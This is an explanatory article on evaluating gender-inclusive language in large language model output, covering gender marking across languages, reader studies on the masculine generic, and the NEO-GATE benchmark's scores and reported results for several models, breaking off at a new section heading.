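# Measuring gender-inclusive language in the output of large language models

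## Gender-inclusive forms and what makes their use correct

Gender-inclusive language refers to people without assuming that they are men or women, or refers to them in the way they have asked for. Familiar examples are "firefighter" in place of "fireman" and "they" for a student whose gender the writer doesn't know. A less familiar example is the pronoun *xe* for someone who has chosen it. Many writers instead use the terms "gender-fair language" or "gender-neutral language", which have slightly different meanings.

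Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to choose words for people when they translate, rewrite or compose text. Researchers test whether those words are inclusive, but before they can compute a score, someone has to decide which forms are correct. This is difficult because the right form depends on the language's grammar and on what the text reveals about the referent, the person or group a word refers to. More than one inclusive form may also fit the same place in a sentence.

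### How languages mark gender

Languages differ widely in how often they force a speaker to reveal a person's gender. Finnish and Turkish have a single pronoun where English has *he* and *she*. English shows gender mainly in its pronouns and leaves most nouns unmarked. German, Italian and Spanish are grammatical gender languages, in which every noun, even a word for furniture, belongs to a gender class and the words around it change to agree with it. Friedrich and Krenz (2025), in *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures*, set out a five-step version of this scale, with Dutch and Norwegian between English and German.

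Here is one sentence in three languages:

| Language | Masculine | Feminine | Inclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | A new teacher has arrived. | A new teacher has arrived. | A new teacher has arrived. |
| Italian | Un nuovo maestro è arrivato. | Una nuova maestra è arrivata. | Unə nuovə maestrə è arrivatə. |
| German | Ein neuer Lehrer ist angekommen. | Eine neue Lehrerin ist angekommen. | Ein\*e neue\*r Lehrer\*in ist angekommen. |

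The English sentence doesn't indicate the person's gender; only a later pronoun would ("*She* is waiting outside"). Italian marks the gender four times, on the article, the adjective, the noun and the participle. German marks it three times, because its participle stays the same. A translator into either language has to add the missing information or find a way to avoid it.

An evaluator who only counted masculine and feminine endings would also get some words wrong. Foppolo and Durante (2026), in *Gender and grammar and gender in grammar*, point to Italian nouns such as *cantante* ("singer"), which have the same form for a man and a woman, so that only the article shows the gender. *La vittima* ("the victim") is grammatically feminine even when the victim is a man.

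### The masculine generic and how readers take it

The traditional solution is the masculine generic, a masculine form used for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown. In the review *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2009) report that French-speaking Swiss children learn at seven or eight that masculine words generally refer to men and feminine words to women, but learn only at ten or eleven that the masculine can also refer to mixed groups. The same form therefore has two meanings. *Neutral is not fair enough*, a study of French, gives the example of a teacher with thirty-four *étudiants* (students), only seven of whom are *étudiants* (male students).

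Psychologists have tested for decades whether readers take the masculine generic as neutral, and they mostly find that readers don't. If readers did, a test could mark it correct and much of the difficulty would go away.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2008 as *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues gave readers pairs of sentences in French, German or English. The first sentence introduced a group by its role, for instance spies coming out of a meeting room. The second mentioned some of the women in the group, or some of the men. Readers had to say whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first. Under the rule taught in school, it always was. The researchers used 36 role names, twelve that people associate with men, twelve with women and twelve in between. The French and German role names were always in the masculine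 plural. English served as the control because none of the English role names was marked for gender.

English readers followed the stereotypes, accepting men more readily among engineers, women more readily among nurses, and both equally for neutral roles such as pedestrians. French and German readers accepted men more readily in every category, so the grammatical form influenced their responses more than their beliefs about the job did. This was true even for beauticians, although German respondents in an earlier survey had estimated that 11% of beauticians were men.

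English also has a masculine generic, the pronoun *he*. The 2009 review describes an experiment in which Hyde gave American participants a sentence about children in general that used *he* or *his*, then asked them to write a story about the character it introduced. Only 21% of the college students' stories and 7% of the elementary school children's stories were about a girl or a woman.

The 2008 design has a weakness, because comparing languages also means comparing cultures. A cleaner test keeps the language fixed and varies the wording at random. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, with 2,697 German speakers recruited through twelve laboratories. Participants thought they were answering a survey about media knowledge. They were asked to name three politicians, three singers, three athletes and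 so on, and only the form of the noun in the instruction differed between groups. Across the four categories that the researchers took from an older study, participants who saw the masculine generic named about 2.5 women out of a possible twelve. Those who saw a paired form ("female politicians and male politicians") named 3.6. Those who saw *PolitikerInnen* named 5.5, but some of them may have read it as "women", since only the capital I distinguishes it from the feminine plural.

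In the same study, neutral wording such as "three persons in politics" produced only about 19% more women than the masculine generic, while the gender star (*Politiker\*innen*) produced about 56% more. So part of the male skew doesn't come from the masculine form. People think of men first even when the wording is neutral, and inclusive forms differ in how much they counteract this. In the French experiment *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?*, inclusive forms removed or reduced the male bias for some professions but led readers to overestimate the share of women in professions that people associate with men.

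Some studies also report null results, and *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a paper on Polish, cites two of them. Still, the overall evidence is clear enough for testing models that an evaluator can't treat the masculine generic as neutral. When a model uses it for someone whose gender the input leaves open, that is a gender assumption, meaning that the output assigns a gender that nothing in the input supports.

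### The inclusive options and their costs

Writers who want to avoid that assumption have six main options.

| Option | Example | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular *they* | The teacher forgot *their* bag. | An existing plural pronoun stands for one person. |
| Neopronoun | The teacher forgot *xyr* bag. | A newly coined pronoun, here from the set xe/xem/xyr, replaces *he* or *she*. |
| Neutralisation | *Lehrkräfte* ("teaching staff") | Existing words that show no gender replace a gendered noun. |
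| Paired form | *Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* | The phrase names women and men separately. |
| Gender star | *Lehrer\*innen* | A star joins the masculine form or the stem to the feminine ending. |
| Neomorpheme | *maestrə* | A new word ending replaces the masculine *-o* or feminine *-a*. |

Most of these forms have variants. In German, some writers use a colon or an underscore instead of the gender star. For Italian, writers have proposed *-u*, an asterisk and the schwa (ə), and one system that uses the schwa has a separate symbol for plurals. No authority has settled on one variant in either language, so an evaluator has to specify in advance which variant counts.

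Neutralisation needs no new spelling, but it can make a sentence much longer. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, start from a seven-word Italian sentence, "Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici" ("I like being surrounded by my friends"), which uses masculine generics for the speaker and the friends. One neutral version has eight words and replaces "my friends" with *persone amiche*, "people who are friends". (The feminine ending of *amiche* agrees with the noun *persone* and doesn't indicate anyone's gender.) Another version needs thirteen words and amounts to "I like that there are people around me who I consider my friends", which would sound unnatural in speech but might be acceptable in an official letter. For some words, such as "parent", Italian arguably has no neutral substitute.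 Paired forms are also long, whereas the star and the neomorpheme add a character or two at most.

Critics often say that inclusive forms make a text harder to follow, and experiments in German support this mainly for the gender star in the singular. Friedrich and Krenz collected the effect sizes from these experiments, which give the difference in rated comprehensibility between the inclusive and masculine versions in standard deviations. No experiment found a significant loss for paired forms, and one of four did for the star in the plural. All three that tested the star in the singular found large losses, of 0.56, 1.05 and 1.16 standard deviations. This may be because only the noun changes in the plural (*neue Lehrer\*innen*), while the singular also needs a star on the article and the adjective (*ein\*e neue\*r Lehrer\*in*). Friedrich and Krenz also had 272 people watch a lecture that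 used either masculine forms or the star, which was written on the slides and spoken as a short pause. They found no significant difference in comprehensibility or appeal, but nearly all the inclusive forms were plurals, and most of the audience had at least the school-leaving certificate that German universities require. Readers also seem to adapt. In a French experiment described in the 2009 review by Gygax and colleagues, the first unfamiliar form in a text slowed reading, but readers soon returned to their normal pace.

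The evidence on Italian neomorphemes is thinner and less encouraging. Abbondanza, Galimberti and colleagues (2024) found that the schwa only partly removes the gender that people associate with a noun; *direttorə*, for example, still looks and sounds like the masculine *direttore*. When Foppolo and Durante tracked the eyes of 48 native speakers, participles ending in a schwa took longer to read than feminine ones, even when the subject also ended in a schwa. They also worry that the form might exclude people with reading difficulties. Participants in the experiments by Marenghi, Cardinaletti and Suozzi, in *Inclusive Language in Italian*, found the ending easy to interpret but hard to pronounce, though their interpretations varied. Asked to match a plural in *-ə* to a picture, they most often picked a group made up only of non-binary people, and next most often a mixed group of men and women.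 Some readers may therefore think a form intended for everybody refers only to non-binary people.

Singular *they* is the most widely recognised and accepted gender-inclusive form. English speakers have used it since the late 1300s, and by 2022 almost all American participants in one study knew that it could also refer to a non-binary person, according to Renström (2025), in *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*. About a quarter knew the neopronoun *ze*, and some readers who came across it took it for a misprint of *he*. Swedes were quite negative about the new pronoun *hen* in 2012, but their attitudes softened over the following decade. Lange and von Stockhausen (2025), in *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?*, note that some policies forbid certain inclusive forms in schools or official correspondence. A test score can't settle the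 political dispute over whether people ought to use these forms.

The options also differ in whom they include. "Female teachers and male teachers" leaves out anyone who is neither. Neutralisation includes everyone but makes no gender visible, and Piergentili and colleagues observe that some people choose a neopronoun or a neomorpheme precisely to state openly who they are. There is no complete list of pronouns, and Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022) argue in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* that language technology should treat them as an open set, to which people keep adding.

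### When an inclusive form is wrong

It would be easy to test a model by counting inclusive forms and calling a higher count better. That would be a mistake, because a form can be present and still be wrong. Whether it belongs depends on the input, and crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | The output has a neutral form | The output has no neutral form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The input calls for one** | Correct: "A new teacher has arrived" becomes *Unə nuovə maestrə è arrivatə*. | Gender assumption: the same sentence becomes *Un nuovo maestro è arrivato*. |
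| **The input doesn't call for one** | Misplaced form: "The table is new" becomes *Lə tavolə è nuovə*. | Correct: "My sister is a teacher" becomes *Mia sorella è una maestra*. |

*Tavolo* ("table") is masculine only in the grammatical sense, so it has no gender to neutralise, but a model that has just learned from a prompt to replace *-o* with *-ə* may change it along with the words for people. Piergentili and colleagues call this mis-generation and warn that too much of it makes a translation unintelligible. The sister example is in the bottom row for a different reason, which is that the English sentence states her gender and *Mia sorella è unə maestrə* would remove information given in the source.

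Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A model could avoid misplacing schwas by never writing one. It could also avoid assuming anyone's gender by putting a schwa on every word, but its Italian would be unreadable. If a test used only sentences from the top row, a model that added schwas indiscriminately could score as well as a careful one, so the word-level scores for neomorphemes come with a separate count of misplaced forms.

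The grid also leaves out two things, the first of which is grammar. *Studenten\*innen* contains a star and refers to people, but it is malformed because the star should follow the stem, as in *Student\*innen*. People make this mistake too. For *The Lou Dataset*, Waldis, Birrer and colleagues (2024) asked eight amateurs with moderate experience to rewrite German texts inclusively, using software suggestions. A professional proofreader then had to correct 17% of the rewrites on average, and 31% of those with the gender star in social media posts. A test built from unchecked reference answers would therefore contain errors of its own.

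The other omission is the person's own choice of pronouns. Calling someone who uses *xe* by the pronoun *he* is misgendering, because *he* is gendered and contradicts the pronouns given. *They* carries no gender, but it is still the wrong pronoun for that person, as it is for a woman who has said that she uses *she*. Once a text states someone's pronouns, those are the correct ones to use, whether or not they are neutral.

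Even deciding whether the input calls for a neutral form takes human judgement. In *Building Bridges*, Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) wanted to test translation into German using English passages that did not reveal a group's gender. They searched parliamentary speeches and Wikipedia for nouns such as "bloggers", then checked the results by hand and kept only passages where the gender was unclear or the group was mixed. For the Wikipedia passages, they also collected the neighbouring sentences, since a clue to gender can appear a sentence or two away.

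### Why models tend towards the frequent form

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes in everything written so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole output *w₁ … wₙ* is therefore a product:

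P(*w₁ … wₙ* | request) = P(*w₁* | request) × P(*w₂* | request, *w₁*) × … × P(*wₙ* | request, *w₁ … wₙ₋₁*)

Developers train the model to give high probability to the tokens that came next in a very large collection of existing text. If German writers have used *Berater* ("counsellors") far more often than *Berater\*innen* in similar contexts, the model will tend to do so too. Agreement is hard because the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Once the model has written the masculine article *un*, the masculine *nuovo* is by far the most likely next word, so an early choice of gender tends to carry through the sentence. Rare characters may add to the difficulty. Piergentili and colleagues note that some of the symbols in neomorphemes may hardly occur in the training data, and that replacing a common ending with an unusual one can change how the software splits the word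 into tokens.

Results from translation fit this account. Lardelli and colleagues had eight systems, among them Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4, translate 115 nouns for people from English into German without context. In the singular, 93 to 96% of the translations were masculine. For whole passages in the plural, which were examined only for DeepL and GPT-3.5, the share fell to about 85%, and nearly all the other translations were neutral. The neutral translations appeared mostly where German already has a common neutral word, such as *Praktizierende* for "practitioners". The gender star almost never appeared. The language models tested are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern is what one would expect if a form's frequency largely determines whether a system uses it.

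Models tend to use the forms that are most frequent in their training text, but developers can change this tendency by training them further on examples and ratings of good answers. The probability of each form also depends on the prompt, so an instruction to use the schwa makes the schwa more likely. Test results can therefore change a lot with the wording of the prompt.

### The tasks that researchers test

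In translation, the source sentence determines what the output should contain, and the task is hardest from a language like English into one like Italian. In rewriting, the model is instructed to make a text with gendered wording inclusive, such as a job advertisement for a "salesman". The output is then checked for whether the model used neutral forms everywhere they were needed and changed nothing else. Tests of pronoun use introduce a person with a set of pronouns, such as *xe/xem/xyr*, and check whether the model keeps using them.

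Correct use is harder to judge in free writing. If a user asks a model for a story about a nurse without specifying the nurse's gender, the model can make the nurse a woman, so *she* isn't an error in any single story. If the nurse is a woman in ninety-nine stories out of a hundred, the model's choices are skewed, but a reader can only detect this by looking at all the stories together.

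## Scoring word by word with coverage, accuracy and mis-generation

Neomorphemes are easier to score automatically than most inclusive forms, because a program can search for them. If an evaluator decides that "new professors" should become *nuov\* professor\** in Italian, the program only has to look for those two words in the translation. A missing word is harder to interpret, because the model may have written the masculine, used a different noun or produced a word that doesn't exist.

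General measures of translation quality don't separate these cases. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, so a wrong ending on one word hardly changes the score. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020), Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues gave information about the speaker's gender to systems that translate English speech into Italian and French. Accuracy on gender-marked words rose by up to 30 points, while overall translation quality held steady. *FairTranslate* (2025), an English-French benchmark, uses BLEU and COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality. All four models tested scored lowest on inclusive language by both measures. This suggests that inclusive French is hard for them, but the scores don't show whether they wrote masculine forms, malformed ones or just a differently worded sentence.

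Piergentili and colleagues built NEO-GATE to score only the words whose form depends on a person's gender. They took two of its scores, coverage and accuracy, from Gaido and colleagues' work on masculine and feminine forms, and added two more.

### How the benchmark is built

NEO-GATE covers translation from English into Italian. Its 841 English sentences come from an older benchmark, GATE, and none of them reveals the gender of the people it mentions. GATE already had a masculine and a feminine Italian translation of each sentence, which differ only in the words that refer to people. Piergentili and colleagues added a third version with neomorphemes. Lining up the three versions gives a list of the words that change. For "The department chair said they might hire new professors", the list has four entries, or triplets:

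| English | Masculine | Feminine | With the asterisk | With the schwa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | il | la | l\* | lə |
| chair | direttore | direttrice | direttor\* | direttorə |
| new | nuovi | nuove | nuov\* | nuovɜ |
| professors | professori | professoresse | professor\* | professorɜ |

Each triplet has only one neomorpheme form, which uses either the asterisk or the schwa. The schwa system here uses ə for the singular and ɜ for the plural. The remaining words, *del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere*, mean "of the department said that they might hire" and are the same in every version.

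The test has 2,479 triplets, about three per sentence. One linguist marked the words, and a second independently redid 15% of the sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So there's little doubt about which Italian words need a neomorpheme, even though their correct spelling is far from settled.

The benchmark handles the spelling problem with 29 tags. Its files contain *direttor* followed by a tag for "singular ending", which the evaluator replaces with the symbol being tested to give *direttor\** or *direttorə*. The tag stands only for the ending in nouns, adjectives and participles, but for the whole word in articles, prepositions and other function words. This is because *il* and *la* have no stem in common and writers have proposed rival forms. The plural "the", for instance, could be *lɜ*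 or just *ɜ*.

The same 841 sentences can therefore test the asterisk, the schwa or an ending that nobody has proposed yet. This flexibility is useful because screen readers differ in which neomorphemes they can interpret, as Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) note in *GFG*.

The list needs a form for every word that can show gender, whichever symbol it uses. No published guide to Italian neomorphemes covers them all, so Piergentili and colleagues filled the gaps by analogy. For instance, they found examples of some prepositions with a schwa and modelled the others on them. A model that writes *ɜ* where the list has *lɜ* gets no credit, though some people who use the schwa would write *ɜ* too. A fair test has to include the expected forms in the prompt. Otherwise, part of the score measures whether the model happens to use the same convention as the list.

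The English sentences are also one-sided, since they all require neomorphemes and none resembles the earlier example "My sister is a teacher". Frenda and colleagues add that no sentence includes both a person who needs a neutral form and one who doesn't. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model keeps gendered words where they are correct.

### The four scores

To score a translation, the program goes through it word by word and keeps three counts:

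- *matched*: how many of the annotated words appear, in any of their three forms
- *correct*: how many of those appear in the neomorpheme form
- *found*: how many words anywhere in the translation contain a neomorpheme, whether or not they should

With *annotated* as the number of triplets, the scores are:

coverage = *matched* / *annotated*

accuracy = *correct* / *matched*

coverage-weighted accuracy = coverage × accuracy = *correct* / *annotated*

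mis-generation = (*found* − *correct*) / *annotated*

Coverage measures what share of the expected words the model used, and therefore how many words the accuracy score is based on. Accuracy measures how often the model chose the neomorpheme in those words. Neither score alone is enough to rank models. The doctoral thesis *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) compares a system with 90% accuracy and 50% coverage to one with 70% accuracy and 80% coverage. The first has higher accuracy, but it got only 45% of all the annotated words right, against 56% for the second. These percentages are called coverage-weighted accuracy, or weighted accuracy for short.

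Mis-generation counts the neomorphemes that the other scores leave out. It divides this count by the number of annotated words, not the number of neomorphemes in the output, so it can go above 100%.

Here are the scores for three possible translations of the sentence about the department chair, using the asterisk:

| Translation | Matched | Correct | Found | Coverage | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Mis-generation |
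| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L\* direttor\* del dipartiment\* ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovi professor\*. | 4 | 3 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Il direttore del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovi professori. | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| La persona a capo del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovo personale docente. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

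The translation with the asterisks uses the masculine *nuovi* for "new", which lowers accuracy, and wrongly puts an asterisk on the word for "department", which affects only the mis-generation score. Its weighted accuracy of 75% is arguably generous, because each word is scored separately, while a reader of *nuovi professor\** still sees a masculine adjective describing the professors. The translation would fail a test that required the whole sentence to be free of gendered forms.

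The fully masculine translation is good Italian, and its 100% coverage reflects that. The two scores are separate so that the masculine forms lower only accuracy.

The last translation means "The person at the head of the department said they might hire new teaching staff". It doesn't assume anyone's gender, yet its weighted accuracy is 0%, the same as the masculine version's. The paraphrase fails the task because the instructions in this test ask for neomorphemes. But a score of zero doesn't show that a translation assumes gender, and an evaluator who accepts any inclusive wording needs a method that grades the whole sentence.

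The paraphrase begins with *La*, the feminine form in the triplet *il / la / l\**, so the simple word search would count it as a match and raise coverage to 25%. But this *la* belongs to *persona*, a noun that is feminine whatever the person's gender. NEO-GATE guards against such false matches with what Piergentili and colleagues call anchors. An article counts only if the right noun stem follows at the right distance, so here *la* would have to come directly before a word containing *dirett*. With the anchor, the paraphrase matches nothing.

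Even the thesis applies its anchor rule inconsistently. One of its examples is a translation that begins *La sedia del dipartimento*, which wrongly renders the department's "chair" as a piece of furniture, and then uses correct forms for "new professors". Piergentili counts the *La* as a gendered match and gets an accuracy of 67%. The anchor rule would exclude it, and accuracy would be 100%. Weighted accuracy is 50% in both cases, because its formula doesn't include gendered matches. That is a good reason to prefer weighted accuracy when comparing results from different teams, whose programs may handle articles differently.

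Anchors can also make a good translation score badly. Take a model that produces this sentence: *L\* responsabile del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuov\* professor\**. *Responsabile* ("person in charge") has the same form for men and women, so nothing in the sentence is gendered, and no neomorpheme is out of place. But *responsabile* isn't in the list, so the article in front of it has no anchor. The sentence gets a weighted accuracy of 50%. Its *l\** also counts as found but not correct, so the mis-generation score is 25%, the same as for the translation with *dipartiment\**. Mis-generation is therefore an upper limit on misplaced forms, and weighted accuracy is a lower limit on good ones.

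### What four models scored in 2024

Piergentili and colleagues tested four models: a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4; Mixtral, from the French company Mistral; Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters; and Tower, a much smaller model that its developers had tuned for translation. All four are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly useful for showing how the measures behave.

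All of the models got higher COMET scores than a conventional translation system on a general English-Italian translation test, so poor Italian did not cause their problems with neomorphemes.

The simplest version of the test used a prompt with instructions but no examples (a "zero-shot" prompt). The instructions were to use the asterisk or the schwa in place of masculine and feminine endings in words for people. The last column of the table doesn't come from the paper. It gives *correct* as a share of *found*, calculated from the other scores as weighted accuracy / (weighted accuracy + mis-generation).

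| Model and symbol | Coverage | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Mis-generation | Share of neomorphemes that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, asterisk | 57.08 | 74.63 | 42.60 | 45.78 | 48% |
| GPT-4, schwa | 46.91 | 60.19 | 28.24 | 72.77 | 28% |
| Mixtral, asterisk | 35.22 | 37.92 | 13.35 | 52.20 | 20% |
| Mixtral, schwa | 30.05 | 27.79 | 8.35 | 61.44 | 12% |
| Llama 2, asterisk | 56.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 16.70 | 2% |
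| Llama 2, schwa | 57.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 12.79 | 2% |
| Tower, asterisk | 77.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none written |
| Tower, schwa | 77.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none written |

GPT-4's accuracy of 74.63% with the asterisk covers only the words that appeared in one of the listed forms. The test has 2,479 annotated words, so the percentages can be converted to counts. GPT-4 wrote the expected neomorpheme for 1,056 words and a masculine or feminine form for 359. The other 1,064, or 43%, didn't appear in any listed form. GPT-4 also put neomorphemes on 1,135 words where the list had none, slightly more than the number it got right.

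Piergentili and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Mixtral produced many neomorphemes but used most of them incorrectly. The shares in the table clearly support this for Mixtral and for GPT-4 with the schwa. For GPT-4 with the asterisk, only 52% were counted as incorrect, and some of those may be correct forms used with synonyms, like the article in *l\* responsabile*, though we can't tell how many from the scores alone.

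Tower never wrote a neomorpheme, but it had the highest coverage of any model because it translated everything into ordinary gendered Italian. Piergentili and colleagues checked Tower's tuning data and found three instances of ə, all in English text, and none of ɜ or the asterisk. They suggest that this explains why Tower didn't use neomorphemes. They couldn't test the idea on a second model because the other developers haven't published their training data.

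Tower's result also gives a more realistic idea of what a good score looks like. Its translation was fluent and used no neomorphemes, but it still missed more than a fifth of the annotated words, presumably in large part because it chose other vocabulary. A model with Tower's vocabulary and perfect command of neomorphemes would have a weighted accuracy of about 77, not 100. This is only a rough guide, since another model would choose different words.

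Llama 2's accuracy is close to zero, like Tower's, but the two models behaved differently. With the asterisk, Llama 2 produced 8 correct neomorphemes and 414 incorrect ones, or about one for every two sentences. It often responded to the instruction, but almost never correctly. Judged only by coverage and accuracy, the two models would look nearly equal, with different vocabularies.

### Adding examples to the prompt

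Models often do better at an unfamiliar task when the prompt includes a few solved examples (a "few-shot" prompt). Piergentili and colleagues tried one, four and eight examples, taken from a separate set of 100 sentences, and presented them in three formats. For "I never buy flowers for my friends", the *direct* format gave only the translation with neomorphemes, *Non compro mai fiori per l\* mi\* amic\**. The *binary* format put the masculine translation before it, and the *ternary* format put both the masculine and the feminine before it. The models had to produce the same series of translations for each new sentence, and only the last one counted. The longer formats were meant to let a model copy the gendered translation and change only the necessary endings.

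These are GPT-4's scores with eight examples:

| Format | Asterisk: weighted accuracy | Asterisk: mis-generation | Schwa: weighted accuracy | Schwa: mis-generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 48.04 | 25.86 | 43.04 | 25.21 |
| Binary | 55.91 | 44.74 | 58.78 | 46.87 |
| Ternary | 29.85 | 15.45 | 43.11 | 27.11 |

The 58.78 in the binary row is the highest weighted accuracy any model reached. It is more than double GPT-4's zero-shot score with the schwa, and about three quarters of the rough ceiling that Tower's coverage suggests. The schwa looked much harder than the asterisk at first, but that disadvantage disappeared with eight binary examples. Piergentili and colleagues attribute the initial difficulty to the schwa's separate plural symbol.

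Whether this was GPT-4's best setting depends on how serious a misplaced neomorpheme is. Compared with the direct format, the binary format added about 390 correct schwas across the test and about 540 that don't match the list. The share of the model's schwas that were correct was 63% with the direct format and 56% with the binary format. A publisher who plans to have an editor fill in missing forms might therefore prefer the direct format, even though the binary format ranks higher on weighted accuracy.

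More guidance didn't reliably help. GPT-4's weighted accuracy with the asterisk fell from 42.60 with no example to 3.59 with one ternary example. The same model can score anywhere from 4 to 56 with the same symbol depending on the prompt, which is awkward for a benchmark because a published score then reflects both the model and the prompt.

Tower and Llama 2 performed poorly throughout, with best weighted accuracies of 13.44 and 5.40. In its six runs with eight examples, Llama 2 mostly stopped following the format and left out the labels and brackets that the scoring script needed, so Piergentili and colleagues scored only one of those six runs.

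### How accuracy can rise while the text gets worse

Mixtral reached the highest accuracy in the experiment, 90.21, well above GPT-4's best of 82.93. It also misplaced the most neomorphemes, and the two results are connected.

Accuracy leaves out every annotated word that the program can't find. The earlier translation with *nuovi professor\** scored 75% because *nuovi* was masculine. If the model replaces *nuovi* with the non-word *nuo\**, the program no longer recognises the adjective. Only three words now match, and all three are correct, so accuracy rises to 100% even though the translation is worse. Weighted accuracy stays at 75%, coverage drops from 100% to 75%, and mis-generation rises from 25% to 50%.

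A model that uses neomorphemes indiscriminately can still score high on accuracy. Only ordinary masculine or feminine words can lower the score, and such a model writes few of them. Many of its attempts at neomorphemes are malformed and are excluded from the calculation, while those that produce the right word in the right form count in its favour.

Mixtral's outputs with the schwa and one binary example illustrate this. For "I hope the shaman can help us" it wrote *Sperə che lə sciamanə possa aiutarci*. The article and noun for "the shaman" are right, but Mixtral also put a schwa on *spero* ("I hope"), where the *-o* marks the first person, not gender. For "They asked everyone to remain silent" it wrote *Hanno chiesto a tɜ di rimanerə in silenziə*. It shortened the word for "everyone" (*tuttɜ* in the list) to *tɜ* and put a schwa on the verb "remain" and the noun "silence".

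The two sentences contain three annotated words between them. Two of these match and both are correct, so accuracy over the pair is 100%, although neither sentence is acceptable Italian. Mis-generation is 4 / 3, or 133%.

Over all 841 sentences, this setting had a mis-generation score of 198.55 and a weighted accuracy of 14.68. That comes to nearly six unlisted schwas per sentence, and only 7% of the schwas Mixtral wrote were correct. With eight examples instead of one, mis-generation fell to 57.56 and weighted accuracy rose to 36.22.

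Overall, Mixtral's coverage rose and its accuracy fell as the number of examples increased. Piergentili and colleagues interpret this as a better grasp of the task, which seems right for the binary format. In the direct format, however, weighted accuracy fell along with mis-generation. With the asterisk, weighted accuracy dropped from 30.46 to 20.25, so Mixtral seems to have reduced mis-generation partly by going back to gendered words.

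The record accuracy of 90.21 was calculated on at most about 54% of the annotated words. Weighted accuracy is coverage times accuracy, and Mixtral, which set the record, never had a weighted accuracy above 48.97.

### Later uses of the scores

Since 2024, NEO-GATE has mainly been used in CALAMITA, a large collaborative test of language models in Italian that the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics coordinates. Frenda and colleagues designed its Gender-Fair Generation challenge, which has three tasks: finding gendered expressions in Italian text, rewriting them inclusively and translating from English. All three use NEO-GATE alongside other datasets that test neutralisation with existing words. For simplicity, the challenge uses the schwa for both singular and plural. Frenda and colleagues chose weighted accuracy as the main score for neomorphemes and proposed reporting mis-generation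 as well, since mis-generation can reveal problems that a good accuracy score doesn't show.

Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, published the results for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two smaller models built for Italian. They give weighted accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Rewriting | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
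| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| ANITA-8B | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Minerva-7B | 0.45 | 0.28 |

All four did better at rewriting than at translation, partly because of how the rewriting task works. The model receives the benchmark's own masculine translation and has to replace the endings. This input already contains every annotated word, so high coverage is easy to reach. A model that copied its input unchanged would have a coverage of 100% and a weighted accuracy of 0. In translation, the model has to produce the listed words itself.

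Comparing the 0.58 for translation with GPT-4's 58.78 from 2024 supports no more than a guess that an open model had caught up, because the challenge used a simpler form of the schwa and different prompts. GPT-4's own scores varied considerably with the prompt.

Nissim and colleagues left mis-generation out of their results table. However, they read 50 randomly chosen outputs from Llama 3.1 70B for each task and dataset, and in the rewriting task they found the kinds of errors that mis-generation is meant to measure. In 29% of the outputs, the model had put a schwa on words that didn't refer to people or were already neutral, as in *pazientə* for *paziente* ("patient"), which has the same form for men and women. In 28%, it had put a schwa in the right place but got the word wrong, as with *delə* for "of the", which the challenge spells *dellə*. The model's weighted accuracy on this task was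 the highest in the table.

For translation, the same reading classed 46% of the outputs as fully inclusive and 26% as fully gendered. The 46% is lower than the weighted accuracy of 0.58, as one would expect when a sentence can earn credit for some of its words. (The figures for misused schwas in the translations are hard to use. Nissim and colleagues give 40% in one sentence and lower figures of 10% and 16% in the next.)

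There appear to be no published NEO-GATE scores for the leading models of 2026. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Piergentili's thesis, completed in March 2026, still relies on the 2024 experiments for its chapter on neomorphemes. The newer models are far better at following detailed instructions, so the old percentages probably understate what they can do, but it isn't known how much they still over-generate. Finding out wouldn't take much work, because the *Neo-GATE* page of FBK, the Italian research institute where the benchmark originated, links to both the sentences and the scoring code.

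*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), a paper on Polish, scores a model's inclusive proofreading with precision and recall, two standard measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the model's inclusive forms that were right, and recall is the share of the required forms that it supplied. In NEO-GATE's terms, weighted accuracy is a kind of recall, and the 48% calculated for GPT-4 is the corresponding precision. Reporting both reveals over-generation, because a model that puts a neomorpheme on every other word will have low precision regardless of its recall.

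The Polish test also handles competing spellings. Before scoring, a program expands every form with a star or a slash into the full masculine and feminine words, so two ways of writing the same pair count as equal. Something similar would work for *lɜ* and *ɜ* in Italian, but not for *la persona a capo del dipartimento*, because no list of word forms can cover every way of rephrasing a sentence.

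## Scoring neutral translation and rewriting by the sentence

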